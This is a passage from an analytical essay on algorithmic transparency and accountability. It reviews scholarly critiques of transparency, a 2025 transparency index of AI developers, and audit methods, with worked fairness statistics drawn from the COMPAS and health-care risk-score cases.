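| 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72 and AI21 Labs 66, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Twelve of the 13 companies publish results from tests of their models' capabilities, but none adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with those tests, so buyers can't tell whether a model's correct answers were already in its training data.

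The criteria behind the 2025 average changed greatly. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and 55 are new. The researchers also made some old ones stricter because they decided that earlier editions had rewarded disclosures that "were not useful", such as a statement that a language model was capable of "text generation". But some companies also disclose less than they did. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but no longer does, and OpenAI has stopped naming its computing provider. Of the nine companies graded in both years, seven scored lower. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM rose from 64 to 95.

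The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored 68 on average, more than double the average for companies that serve both businesses and consumers. This fits the action cycle fairly well, because business customers can use technical information and switch suppliers, which gives developers a reason to provide it. However, all four companies filled in their own reports, and companies that did so scored about twice as high as the rest. That can't explain the whole gap, because Google, Meta and OpenAI also filled in their own reports and scored much lower than IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. But Amazon, the fourth business-focused company, scored only 39, and four companies are too few to support a firm conclusion.

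There is also evidence that public grading can get companies to disclose more. Eight of the 13 companies in the index now disclose how they protect their models from theft, and the researchers say some did so in response to the index. The index covers the first two steps of the action cycle, but it doesn't test whether anybody then uses the information.

A company can score highly even when it lacks key information. The developer Writer earned every available point for usage data, yet it says it lacks key information from its business customers about how much they use its models and what for. Under the index's rules, a company can earn a point by saying that it doesn't have a fact and naming whoever does. This is fair to honest developers, and regulators learn whom to ask next. But someone who saw only Writer's full marks would expect its disclosures to explain how people use its models.

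Actual figures can also be hard to use. IBM's report gives its model's results on a safety test called ATTAQ, including a score of 0.81 for leaking personal information, where higher is better. A benefits office that wanted to use the model to draft letters would need to know how often the model might put one claimant's details in another's letter, and the office can't work that out from the score.

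## Faulty steps from transparency to accountability

People who expect transparency to lead to accountability usually assume that outsiders who can see a system will know how it works, that they can then object to it, and that somebody will fix it once they do. The action cycle describes what happens when every step succeeds. For about a decade, lawyers, computer scientists and media scholars have argued that the steps often fail and that taking them for granted is bad reasoning.

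Only some of these critics use the word "fallacy". Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, warn of a "transparency fallacy" about legal rights to an explanation. Obar (2015), in *Big Data and The Phantom Public*, applies the word to the idea that people can manage the privacy of their own data. Kroll (2018), who also led the writing of *Accountable Algorithms*, criticizes the opposite mistake in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, the belief that some systems are too complex for anyone to answer for. The inferences that the other critics reject are reconstructed here from their arguments.

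### From seeing to knowing

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) gives the fullest criticism of the first step, listing ten limitations of transparency. The limitations overlap a good deal but fall roughly into three groups: what an observer can learn, how the people involved behave, and what happens afterwards.

Three limitations of transparency concern what an observer can learn. First, people learn how a complicated thing behaves mainly by interacting with it, as children do with building blocks, so looking at it may not be enough to understand it. Second, some systems are hard for even their own engineers to understand. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, the engineers had complete access to the design and still couldn't say exactly where the problem lay. Third, systems change, so even the full code and training data show a system only as it was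 at one moment.

Another four concern people's behaviour. Transparency leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and decide what it means, as if they were shoppers with perfect knowledge of every product. An organisation can hide an embarrassing record by releasing it among hundreds of reams of paper. Professionals guard their expertise, so their openness may be partly a performance. There is little good evidence that openness makes people trust an organisation. People who hold information may also distrust those who would receive it. Leonardo da Vinci, for example, kept the details of his submarine designs secret because he expected readers to use them for murder.

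The remaining three faulty steps concern consequences. Publicity often works by shaming people, and some organisations can tolerate shame. Data brokers, which trade in personal information, have so far outlasted calls to open up. Disclosure can also hurt people, for instance by exposing a vulnerable group to hostile authorities. Finally, a demand for transparency can make complete secrecy and total openness seem like the only options. WikiLeaks set out to release a whole database of Afghan war logs, whereas Edward Snowden gave his documents to journalists and let them decide what the public needed to see.

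Ananny and Crawford conclude that observers should examine the people, data and institutions around a system's code as well as the code itself. That seems right for hiring software, where an employer's decision to ignore low scores matters as much as the scores. But of the limitations of transparency they describe, only those about what observers can learn bear directly on whether seeing a system is enough to understand it. Another limitation, the burying of a record in paperwork, is a fault in a particular disclosure, and a regulator could forbid it.

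*Transparency ≠ Accountability*, by the technology researcher danah boyd (2016), uses the Heartbleed security flaw, which Kroll and colleagues also cite, to show that flaws in public code can go unnoticed for years. Programmers introduced Heartbleed into OpenSSL in 2011, and nobody identified it until 2014, although hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on the code and thousands of expert computer scientists worked with it regularly. Outside readers had very favorable conditions for finding it, since everyone agreed on what the code should do and many businesses had money at stake. With a hiring tool, people don't even agree on what a fair result would be, and boyd thinks they need to settle that question before openness can do much good.

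The example shows that a serious fault can go unnoticed in public code for years. It doesn't show that secret code is any better, since nobody knows how long the flaw would have lasted if fewer people had been able to read the code. boyd's other example, Facebook's News Feed, is stronger. The feed ranks posts for one user by comparing her behaviour with everyone else's, so seeing the algorithm without the data reveals little, and publishing the data would violate other users' privacy.

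Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) argue in *Reclaiming transparency* that this criticism expects too much of transparency, because making information visible was never meant to control anyone. If a forum does nothing with what it can see, they say, people should repair the forum rather than give up on disclosure. They add that citizens who can't read code can benefit from journalists, academics and campaigners who can. These arguments answer most of the ten limitations fairly well, but they don't answer the case of the photo app, in which the people with the most expertise and access still couldn't find the fault.

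### From explanation to remedy

Even if the public can't understand a whole system, a company could tell each person why it made a decision about them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The press described this as a right to an explanation.

Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, doubt that the text guarantees one. The main article on automated decisions covers only those made "solely" by machine, and the word "explanation" appears in a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation but does not usually bind anyone. Their larger objection would apply even to a clear and generous right. They think legislators are inferring that a person who has an explanation has a remedy, and they give several reasons why she may not:

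- She has to suspect a problem, make a request and persist with it. People in Europe have long been able to ask companies for the data held on them, but in practice mainly journalists and insiders use that right effectively.
- The explanation may not reveal the fault. Few designers write discrimination into their software on purpose, and researchers struggle to find accidental bias even with the whole dataset in front of them.
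- It arrives after the decision, often too late to do her any good.

The rejected women in the earlier hiring example would face the second problem. The employer could truthfully tell each of them that short spells in previous jobs had lowered her score, and none would learn of the gap between women and men. They would have to find each other before they could discover it by pooling their answers and comparing them with the men's.

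Edwards and Veale warn that a right to an explanation could fail in the same way as online consent. Consent was meant to give people control over their data, but few people read privacy policies, nobody can negotiate them, and ticking a box mostly protects the company. Lawyers call this the "notice and choice fallacy". With a right to an explanation, companies could send out explanations and change nothing else, while legislators believed they had dealt with the problem. The comparison is only a warning, since in 2018 nobody had much experience of the new right.

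Explanations can remedy one kind of fault, a factual error about an individual. A 2016 French law, which Edwards and Veale view favourably, covers decisions that public bodies make about individuals with the help of an algorithm. On request, the body must say how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it processed and where they came from, and, where appropriate, how much weight each factor carried in that person's case. A benefits claimant whose file wrongly lists a partner at her address could use this information to challenge the error, but it would not help her show that the software flags too many single mothers.

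Edwards and Veale want others, not the affected individuals, to deal with faults of that second kind. The GDPR lets a person authorise an organisation to complain on her behalf. It also permits member states to let organisations complain without any individual's authorisation, which would help when no victim knows she has been harmed. The British government was reluctant to allow this. The GDPR also requires companies to assess high-risk processing before they begin it, when harm can still be prevented. Data protection authorities are supposed to enforce these rules, though Edwards and Veale describe them as badly underfunded and short of technical staff.

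### From publication to understanding

In the 1920s, the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued in *The Phantom Public* that ordinary people can't do all the supervising that democracy asks of them. He complained that no one he knew, presidents and political scientists included, lived up to the ideal of a citizen competent in everything. Obar applies this argument to personal data. People want privacy but can't do all the work of protecting it, so leaving them to manage it themselves rests on the same mistaken ideal.

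Obar proposes that intermediaries, which could be companies or charities, manage people's data for them, much as elected representatives deal with legislation that voters have no time to read. This is a sensible answer to the shortage of time and skill. But the intermediaries must also be held accountable, and a person who can't judge a company's data practices may find it just as hard to judge her intermediary's.

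Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom?* that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a "critical audience", people with the skill, interest and independence to question what an organisation discloses. Their evidence comes from Kolkman's two and a half years of fieldwork on eight models used in government and the analytics industry. Two British government models show how an audience can fall short.

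The 2050 Calculator is a model of energy use and emissions. Its developers made it open source so that anyone could examine the details, but noticed that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that openness made people less inclined to dispute the results. If they were right, people took the label "open source" as a reason not to check the model, perhaps assuming that somebody else had.

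Pensim2, a pensions model, had a more expert audience. The US Congressional Budget Office, which reviewed it, had the skill to do so because it used a model of the same general type, but for the same reason it was unlikely to ask whether that type was the right choice. Expertise was limited even among the people who worked on Pensim2. One developer told Kolkman that he had seen how the spreadsheets applied certain parameters but had "no idea how those parameters were developed in the first place". Outsiders would presumably find the model even harder to understand, and they would have to work quickly, because developers often replace a model before anyone could finish a careful review.

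The evidence from the Calculator is weak because it consists of the developers' impression, and the model's quality may explain why people challenged it less. Pensim2's example is also less discouraging than it looks, because Britain's Institute for Fiscal Studies reviewed the model too, and a second reviewer may question assumptions that the first accepts.

A critical audience doesn't have to be large, because one competent reader who finds a fault can publish it for everyone else. Open-source programmers expect public code to improve this way, and their slogan is that "many eyeballs make bugs shallow". Hoepman (2018), in *Transparency is the perfect cover-up (if the sun does not shine)*, objects that the slogan assumes there are many independent experts, that they have a reason to read other people's code, and that they spread their attention evenly. In fact, experts are scarce, many would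 rather start their own project, and only a few famous projects get the readers they need, which a city's fraud software is unlikely to do. If a government wants people to read what it publishes about such systems, it will probably have to pay them.

### From knowledge to change

An expert may read the documents, find a fault and explain it clearly. Hoepman's main argument is that this is still useless without agency, the ability to get the problem fixed. He compares this with free software, whose licence lets anyone correct a bug and distribute the corrected version. Someone who finds a fault in a government's fraud-detection software has no such licence and can only ask the government to fix it.

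Hoepman describes several obstacles for a person in this position. She has little power against a large organisation. Even if she joins a group or finds a good lawyer, she still needs a law to base her challenge on. If there is a law, the appeal may take more effort than it is worth. As an illustration, he recommends Ken Loach's film *I, Daniel Blake*, about a man's struggle with the British benefits system.

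In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a learning algorithm to help assess claims, and it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. As Busuioc and colleagues recount, families wrongly accused of fraud went bankrupt and broke apart, and thousands of children went into foster care. People who tried to challenge the system were told that officials could not see the algorithm's inputs. Officials reportedly justified some decisions by saying "because the algorithm said so". These families lacked both information and agency. Seeing the inputs might have helped some of them, but only if an official had been willing and able to overrule the score.

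Hoepman concedes that organisations which have to be open will behave more diligently most of the time. Officials who expect a journalist to read their figures may check them first, so openness can improve their conduct even if no outsider acts. However, Hoepman offers no evidence for "most of the time". The effect presumably depends on officials expecting a reader who could cause them trouble, so a register that nobody has consulted for three years is unlikely to produce it.

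Hoepman also treats agency as something people either have or lack when the information reaches them, but they can sometimes use the information to gain it. American campaigners had no authority over banks, but they took published lending figures to regulators who did. In the Dutch case, the data protection authority and a parliamentary committee both published reports in 2020, and a parliament can question ministers in a way that parents can't. Hoepman is right that somebody must have agency, but it doesn't have to be the person who was harmed or the one who found the fault.

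### From the provider's account to disclosure

All this assumes that the published information is true. Busuioc and colleagues worry that when a company explains its system, people will infer that it has disclosed the system, an inference that developers have good reason to encourage.

They distinguish two "logics" of transparency. Under the logic of disclosure, an organisation releases the material itself, such as minutes, datasets or code, and outsiders draw their own conclusions. Under the logic of communication, it keeps the material and describes it. A description is easier to follow, but the organisation being scrutinised chooses what goes into it. The European Central Bank took this approach when it was pressed to be more open. It resisted requests for the raw material and said that transparency also meant structuring information so the public could understand it.

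In AI the equivalent is a post-hoc explanation. To produce one, a developer usually builds a simpler model that imitates the outputs of a complicated model nobody can read, then presents the simpler model's workings as the explanation.

Suppose that the city's fraud software relies heavily on postcode. To explain its decisions, the developer fits a simple model that uses only missed appointments and changes of address. Both are more common in the neighbourhoods the software flags most, so the simple model picks out nine in ten of the same people. A claimant who asks why the software flagged her is told that she missed an appointment. She did miss one, so the explanation sounds right, but the missed appointment played no part in her score.

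An explanation model can't fully match the original model. Busuioc and colleagues quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who points out that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model, making the original unnecessary. Different methods can also give different explanations of the same decision, so a developer can choose the one that suits its interests. Researchers have shown that a model's owner can deliberately build an explanation model that hides bias from outside auditors.

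The EU's AI Act was still a draft when Busuioc and colleagues wrote. The draft required high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for their users, meaning deployers, but left developers to judge what was sufficient. Regulators could demand source code and training data if they needed them, but had to keep what they learned confidential. Public bodies may know no more than anyone else about the algorithms they use. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that ministries that had outsourced their algorithms knew little about the algorithms' quality, and that one minister referred the auditors to the supplier.

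Busuioc and colleagues therefore want public authorities to require suppliers to give up secrecy as a condition of sale. They also want authorities to prefer models simple enough for people to read directly, because researchers have built readable models that match secret ones on many public tasks, including predicting reoffending.

The two logics are less distinct than the argument implies. An organisation also writes its own minutes and decides which data to collect, so raw material is partly its own account. Raw material is still harder to falsify, because a false entry has to agree with many others. Busuioc and colleagues accept that raw material can be hard to use and that accessible descriptions have value. In the fraud case, the claimant needs the short explanation and would gain nothing from a file of model weights. An auditor who could run the software could check the explanation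 for her by altering the missed appointment in her record and seeing whether the score changed.

### From complexity to impunity

People who accept all these criticisms may conclude, conveniently for developers, that if nobody can understand a modern AI system, it seems unfair to hold anyone responsible for what it does.

Versions of this excuse are older than machine learning. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (2017) cites four barriers to accountability in a computerised society that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described about twenty years earlier: many people contribute to each system, everyone accepts bugs as inevitable, it is easy to blame the computer, and software developers refuse to answer for their products.

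Kroll calls the idea that some systems are inherently inscrutable a "category error", because it is about the machinery, while the important questions are about the people who chose to use it. Somebody decided the system was fit for a purpose and must have had reasons. Outsiders can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered, why they rejected them, and how they know the system meets its requirements in practice. If the developer has no answers, Kroll would call that malpractice. The law already treats doctors similarly, since they can be negligent even though they can't foresee every outcome.

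A credit model might learn to use the quality of an applicant's clothing. The pattern could be real, since well-dressed people may well have higher incomes. A reviewer can still reject the model without knowing its internal arithmetic, because wearing nice clothes does not make anyone creditworthy.

Outsiders can also learn a lot from a system's results alone. COMPAS is a commercial system that scores people arrested in the United States on their risk of re-arrest, and courts use it in decisions such as bail. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black arrestees as high risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. Kroll notes that this gap follows mathematically from the difference in re-arrest rates between the two groups and the designers' requirement that a score mean the same risk for everyone.

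Suppose, as a simplified case, that 60% of people rated "high risk" and 10% of people rated "low risk" are later re-arrested, whatever group they belong to. In a group of 1,000 people with 400 re-arrests, the software must rate 600 as high risk, wrongly including 240 (40%) of the 600 people who are not re-arrested. In a group of 1,000 with 200 re-arrests, it rates only 200 as high risk, wrongly including 80 (10%) of the 800 who are not re-arrested. This calculation does not depend on how the model works inside. Somebody chose to give the score the same meaning in both groups and to accept unequal errors, and that person can be asked to defend the choice.

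Technical opacity may also be less common than people assume. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2017) points out that many decision-making systems use fairly simple methods, such as decision trees, and that promising ways exist to explain individual outputs of even complex systems.

Kroll's argument establishes that somebody is answerable, but not that outsiders can get an answer. He admits that the people who need design records for a review generally can't get them. He also says that such records almost always exist, but acknowledges that too many developers apply machine learning to data without thinking about what the system is for. In those cases there may be little to disclose. Busuioc (2021), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, adds that people who can't understand how a system works can't meaningfully contest its decisions, so the public loses the complaints that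 would have revealed the system's faults.

Kroll's argument is also harder to apply to chatbots than to the systems of 2018. A bail score has one purpose, so a reviewer can ask for evidence that the score serves it. People use a chatbot to write essays, plan medical treatment and draft letters about benefits, and its developer never judged it fit for each of these uses. But a city that uses a chatbot to draft letters has judged it fit for that use, so the city would be the one to answer Kroll's questions.

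### Insufficient, unnecessary or harmful

Critics of transparency may mean that it is not enough for accountability, that accountability doesn't need it, or that it does damage. Their arguments support some of these claims much better than others.

Critics and defenders of disclosure agree that transparency is insufficient for accountability. Busuioc and colleagues call it "an indispensable first step" but say in the same sentence that it is not sufficient on its own.

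The claim that transparency is unnecessary holds only in a narrow form. Ananny and Crawford say that looking inside a system is "sometimes unnecessary and always insufficient", and Kroll says that disclosing source code or data is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Both statements are about the inside of the system. Researchers can find out how often a bail score is wrong about each group from the scores and later arrests, without the code. But they still need to know that the system exists and what people use it for, and Kroll counts that as transparency. Other questions require access to the model. Journalists and computer scientists have partly reconstructed COMPAS several times, and Busuioc and colleagues quote one verdict on the result: "COMPAS may still be biased, but we can't tell". None of these arguments shows that a forum could hold anyone to account without any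 disclosure.

Whether transparency is harmful depends on what an organisation discloses and to whom. Publishing benefit claimants' records would hurt them. Gaming matters less when people can raise their scores only by doing what the system is meant to encourage, as with the nursing licence. Busuioc and colleagues report Rudin's view that well-designed systems work this way. A system that looks for benefits fraud in people's water usage is easier to fool, but mainly because water usage is a poor sign of fraud.

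The subtlest supposed harm is false reassurance, in which an open-source label or a legal right persuades people that someone is dealing with the problem. A weak audit can have the same effect, which critics call audit-washing. This is plausible, but the evidence consists mostly of the Calculator developers' impression and the comparison with online consent. Neither compares an open system with an otherwise similar secret one, so neither shows that people would have been better off with less information. If a city stopped explaining its fraud scores because of this warning, the claimant whose partner had moved out would lose her chance to correct the file, and the other people the city had wrongly flagged would gain nothing.

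## How an outside audit measures a deployed system

An auditor can measure what a system does instead of relying on the developer's explanation of it. Roughly in order, she chooses a target, an expectation and a design, collects data, compares the results with the expectation, and states how uncertain those results are. The later steps are mostly statistics, but the early choices can determine the result before she collects any data.

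### The target and the expectation

SABRE, a computerised airline reservation system launched in 1960, belonged to American Airlines but also listed other airlines' flights. The company noticed that people tended to choose the first flight on the screen, and it adjusted the ranking to favour its own. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) recounts that travel agents and competitors found American flights at the top that were much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The airline's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that favouring its own flights was the reason for building the system. The two sides disagreed about what the airline owed to everyone else, so better measurement would not have settled the argument. In 1984 regulators required operators of such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

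An auditor of hiring software first has to specify the version of the software, the employer, the jobs, the cut-off score and the dates she is testing. "Eightfold's software" is too vague, because employers can use its scores differently. One employer might read every application that scores at least 3 out of 5, and another only those that score at least 4.5. The same scores could then produce a small gap between the shares of men's and women's applications that are read at the first employer and a large gap at the second.

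She also has to choose an expectation, and there are several reasonable ones:

- Two applications that differ only in the applicant's name get the same score.
- The tool selects similar shares of each group.
- The tool rejects good candidates equally often in each group.
- A given score predicts the same job performance in each group.

A tool can meet some of these expectations and fail others. Sandvig and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that algorithms had no agreed equivalent of accounting standards. Employment is unusual in having a numerical guideline, the four-fifths rule, which concerns the second expectation.

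### Paired tests

Testing the first expectation requires a paired test, in which only one attribute differs. US government economists developed the method in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In the version for jobs, researchers write equivalent résumés, randomly assign each a name such as "Emily" or "Lakisha", and send them to real employers. Because the names are assigned at random, a difference in replies that is too large to be chance must come from the name. Tests with human actors are less well controlled, since two people always differ in more than their race, and actors who expect discrimination may unintentionally provoke it.

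An auditor can test hiring software more strictly than she can test a human recruiter, because she can submit the same résumé twice under different names. A recruiter would probably notice the duplicate. If the software always gives the same output for the same input, one pair with different scores proves that the name affected the score. If the output varies from run to run, she has to repeat each submission to separate the effect of the name from random variation.

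A paired test covers only the attribute the auditor changes. In a *Nature* article reprinted by Stoyanovich and Wood in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus warn that such experiments can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of something like ethnicity are as easy to change as a name. A name test would also miss a penalty for short stints in previous jobs, since both résumés have the same job history. Comparing selection rates could reveal the resulting gap between men and women but not its cause, so an auditor has good reason to run both tests when possible.

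### Five designs for auditing a platform

For online platforms, Sandvig and colleagues described five designs.

In a **code review**, the auditor reads the algorithm's code. She may be able to tell whether it uses a forbidden input, but she usually can't tell how it will treat different groups, because that depends on the data as well as the code. Reddit published most of its ranking code but kept a piece secret so that spammers could not exploit it. Expert programmers disagreed in public about what one part of the published code did, and people investigating it had to run data through the code to find out.

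In a **user survey**, an auditor asks people what they experienced on a platform, or asks them to share their searches and results. This captures what real users see and doesn't disturb the platform. But it can't establish a cause, because the auditor doesn't assign users to groups at random. If poorer users get worse results, they may have searched for different things. People also misremember, and they may not want to discuss their income or health. Software that saves the pages they visit means they don't have to rely on memory, but it intrudes further on their privacy.

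**Scraping** means using a program to send a platform many requests and save the replies. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used it to find the 76,897 micro-genres into which Netflix had sorted its films. Scraping works well for public information but reveals much less about personalised results, because the program doesn't behave like a user. As with a survey, the lack of random assignment also makes it hard to tell what caused the results.

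**Invented accounts**, often called sock puppets, are the closest to a classic paired test. Programs pose as users, and the auditor chooses each user's traits. This lets her isolate a cause and study sensitive attributes such as HIV status without questioning anyone who has the condition. Asplund, Eslami and colleagues (2020), in *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, used the method on housing sites and described how to train and verify a profile for a given demographic group. Verification matters because a finding of no discrimination is worthless if the profile never signaled membership in that group to the site. Because the users are invented, even a sound result doesn't show how many real users the platform treats badly.

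With **recruited users**, the auditor pays people or finds volunteers to carry out set tasks, such as running the same search in many countries and sending in what they see. Sandvig and colleagues considered this the most promising design, partly for legal reasons. They feared that scraping and invented accounts would violate US computer crime law as it then stood, whereas a person using a website by hand probably would not. Recruiting enough people can be expensive, and if they pretend to be someone else, the platform still receives false data.

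All five are better suited to public websites than to hiring software, which outsiders often can't query. The best evidence about a hiring tool may be the employer's own records, so what an auditor can measure depends on whether she can get those records.

### A hiring tool worked through

Suppose an auditor does get the records. The tool selected 150 of 500 applicants in group A and 115 of 500 in group B. If a and b are the two selection rates, then a = 150/500 = 0.30 and b = 115/500 = 0.23. She can compare them by subtraction or division:

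gap = a − b = 0.30 − 0.23 = 0.07, or 7 percentage points

impact ratio = b / a = 0.23 / 0.30 ≈ 0.77

The ratio falls below 0.8, the threshold in the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths guideline. Many audits would report a failure on that basis alone. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, object that comparing a single figure with a threshold treats a group of 10 people like a group of 10,000. A different 500 applicants from each group would have produced slightly different rates, and the auditor needs to know how much those rates could plausibly vary.

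For large groups, a standard 95% confidence interval for the gap, with n applicants in each group, is:

(a − b) ± 1.96 × √( a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/n )

= 0.07 ± 1.96 × √( 0.00042 + 0.00035 )

≈ 0.07 ± 0.055

The gap is therefore somewhere between about 1.5 and 12.5 points. Zero is outside the interval, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For the ratio, statisticians usually calculate the interval on a logarithmic scale and then convert it back:

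ln(b/a) ± 1.96 × √( (1 − a)/(a × n) + (1 − b)/(b × n) )

≈ −0.266 ± 0.209

This gives a ratio between about 0.62 and 0.94, a range that includes 0.8. The auditor has established that the tool selects group B at a lower rate, but not that the underlying ratio is below 0.8. If that ratio were exactly 0.8, about a third of samples this size would produce a ratio of 0.77 or lower. The whole interval would fall below 0.8 only if the tool had selected 95 or fewer people from group B.

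The interval matters when somebody wants to infer how the tool will treat the next applicants. If these 1,000 people were all of an employer's applicants, the employer could fairly say that the counts of past selections, 150 people from one group and 115 from the other, have no sampling error.

With only 100 applicants per group and the same rates, the interval for the gap runs from about −5 to 19 points, and the interval for the ratio from about 0.48 to 1.22. The auditor could not even say which group the tool favours. Before collecting data, she can estimate how many applicants she would need for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size, which statisticians call 80% power:

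n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) ) / (a − b)²

= 7.84 × 0.387 / 0.0049

≈ 620 per group

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, or the chance of detecting a real gap, at 80%. With 500 applicants per group, that chance was only about 71%. Showing that a true ratio of 0.77 is below 0.8 would take nearly 25,000 applicants per group, because the two numbers are so close. Few employers could supply that many for one job.

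Some groups are too small for an audit to detect a disadvantage. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a system rejects 90% of people overall, their test can detect a disadvantage only in groups of at least 35, and at that size only if every member is rejected. Auditors who look at combinations of traits, such as older Black women, quickly reach groups this small. They also make many comparisons, which raises the risk of false alarms. If a tool treats 20 groups identically and an auditor tests each one separately at the 5% level, she has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

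Ferrara and colleagues would replace fixed thresholds with a test of whether the gap differs from zero. This deals with small samples, but in very large ones it flags gaps that hardly anyone would call important. With a million applicants per group, for example, rates of 30% and 29.8% would fail the test. They also describe the four-fifths rule as a limit of 0.2 on the difference between the rates, when it is a limit on their ratio. With a gap of 0.07, the hiring tool would easily pass their version of the rule but fail the real one. An auditor can avoid both problems by reporting the gap and the ratio, each with its interval, so that readers can see how large the disparity is and how certain the estimates are.

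A disparity that chance can't explain may still have an innocent cause. Suppose the employer has two vacancies, and the tool selects 40% of applicants for the first and 10% for the second, whatever their group. If two-thirds of group A applied for the first job but only 43% of group B did, the overall rates would be 30% and 23%, as in the example. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out more generally that standard metrics can't separate unjustified bias from the effect of legitimate, job-related differences. The auditor can check for such differences by comparing the groups' selection rates within each job. She should be careful about what she adjusts for, though, because if the employer had steered group B towards the second job, adjusting for the job would hide the discrimination.

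### How the expectation decided the COMPAS dispute

The two sides in the dispute over COMPAS, a re-arrest score, largely agreed on the numbers but disagreed about whether the system was biased. ProPublica published its audit of the score in 2016 and described the method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters chose Broward County, Florida, partly because the state has strong open-records laws, and obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014. They kept people scored before trial and matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 cases, just under 4% of the matches were wrong. The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and a score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction of higher risk.

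| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the developer, pointed to the last row, which shows that a higher-risk rating meant nearly the same thing for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this property predictive parity. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were also well calibrated: people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race.

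Both sides could be right because, as Kroll also notes, these quantities constrain one another. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of people rated higher risk who reoffend, FNR the share of reoffenders rated low risk, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk. Chouldechova shows that:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool had COMPAS's overall PPV (61%) and FNR (37%) for both Black and white defendants. Because the two groups reoffended at different rates, the tool would still wrongly rate about 42% of Black non-reoffenders as higher risk, compared with 26% of white ones. The real gap was wider because COMPAS also rated a larger share of white reoffenders than Black reoffenders as lower risk.

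In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. Unless two groups reoffend at equal rates or the score predicts perfectly, a score can't meet three conditions at once: it is calibrated within each group, reoffenders in both groups get the same average score, and non-reoffenders in both groups get the same average score. A score can come close to meeting all three only if the groups reoffend at nearly equal rates or it predicts almost perfectly. The proof also applies to a judge who estimates risks without software.

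A court could equalise the errors by using a different cut-off for each race. But a higher-risk rating would then mean different things depending on the defendant's race, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to take race into account. Mathematically, somebody must choose between equal errors and consistent ratings, but some choices may be better than others. ProPublica answered Northpointe by distinguishing the judges who use the score from the defendants affected by its mistakes. Judges want a rating to mean the same thing each time, while a defendant who would not have reoffended cares about her chance of being wrongly flagged.

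For Chouldechova, the choice of expectation depends on what happens to people with high scores. If they get longer sentences, unequal errors mean that people in one group who would not have reoffended serve more time than their counterparts in the other. If a high score brings extra help instead, the same errors look much less harmful. This approach seems better than asking which formula best captures fairness in general, and it requires the auditor to find out how the court uses the score.

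*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that ProPublica misapplied a cut-off date, which inflated the overall reoffending rate in its data from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main comparison still held. It had more effect on the share of higher-risk people who reoffended, because that figure depends on how many reoffenders are in the data. Outsiders could check the comparison because ProPublica had published its data.

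### How the choice of outcome hid a disparity

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute used new arrests to measure reoffending, but arrests are an imperfect measure, especially if the police watch some groups more closely than others. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 health-care audit by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, shows how much the choice of outcome can matter. It examined commercial software that helped US health systems decide which patients should get extra care, such as attention from dedicated nurses. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, and doctors considered those between the 55th and 97th.

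The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and obtained scores, insurance claims and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They first compared the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients, averaging 4.8 compared with 3.8.

To find the cause, they compared the same scores with patients' later costs, which the software was predicting. By that measure the software looked fair. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. The cause was that the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions. Poverty and distrust of doctors may have kept some Black patients from getting care, and doctors may have treated them differently. Software that predicted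 costs accurately was therefore bound to underestimate Black patients' needs.

To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated swaps around the 97th percentile. They replaced healthier white patients above the line with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure is a little misleading as a target, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year that the software was trying to predict. The researchers also trained three models of their own, which had to predict from earlier data:

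| Outcome the model predicted | Black share of the highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
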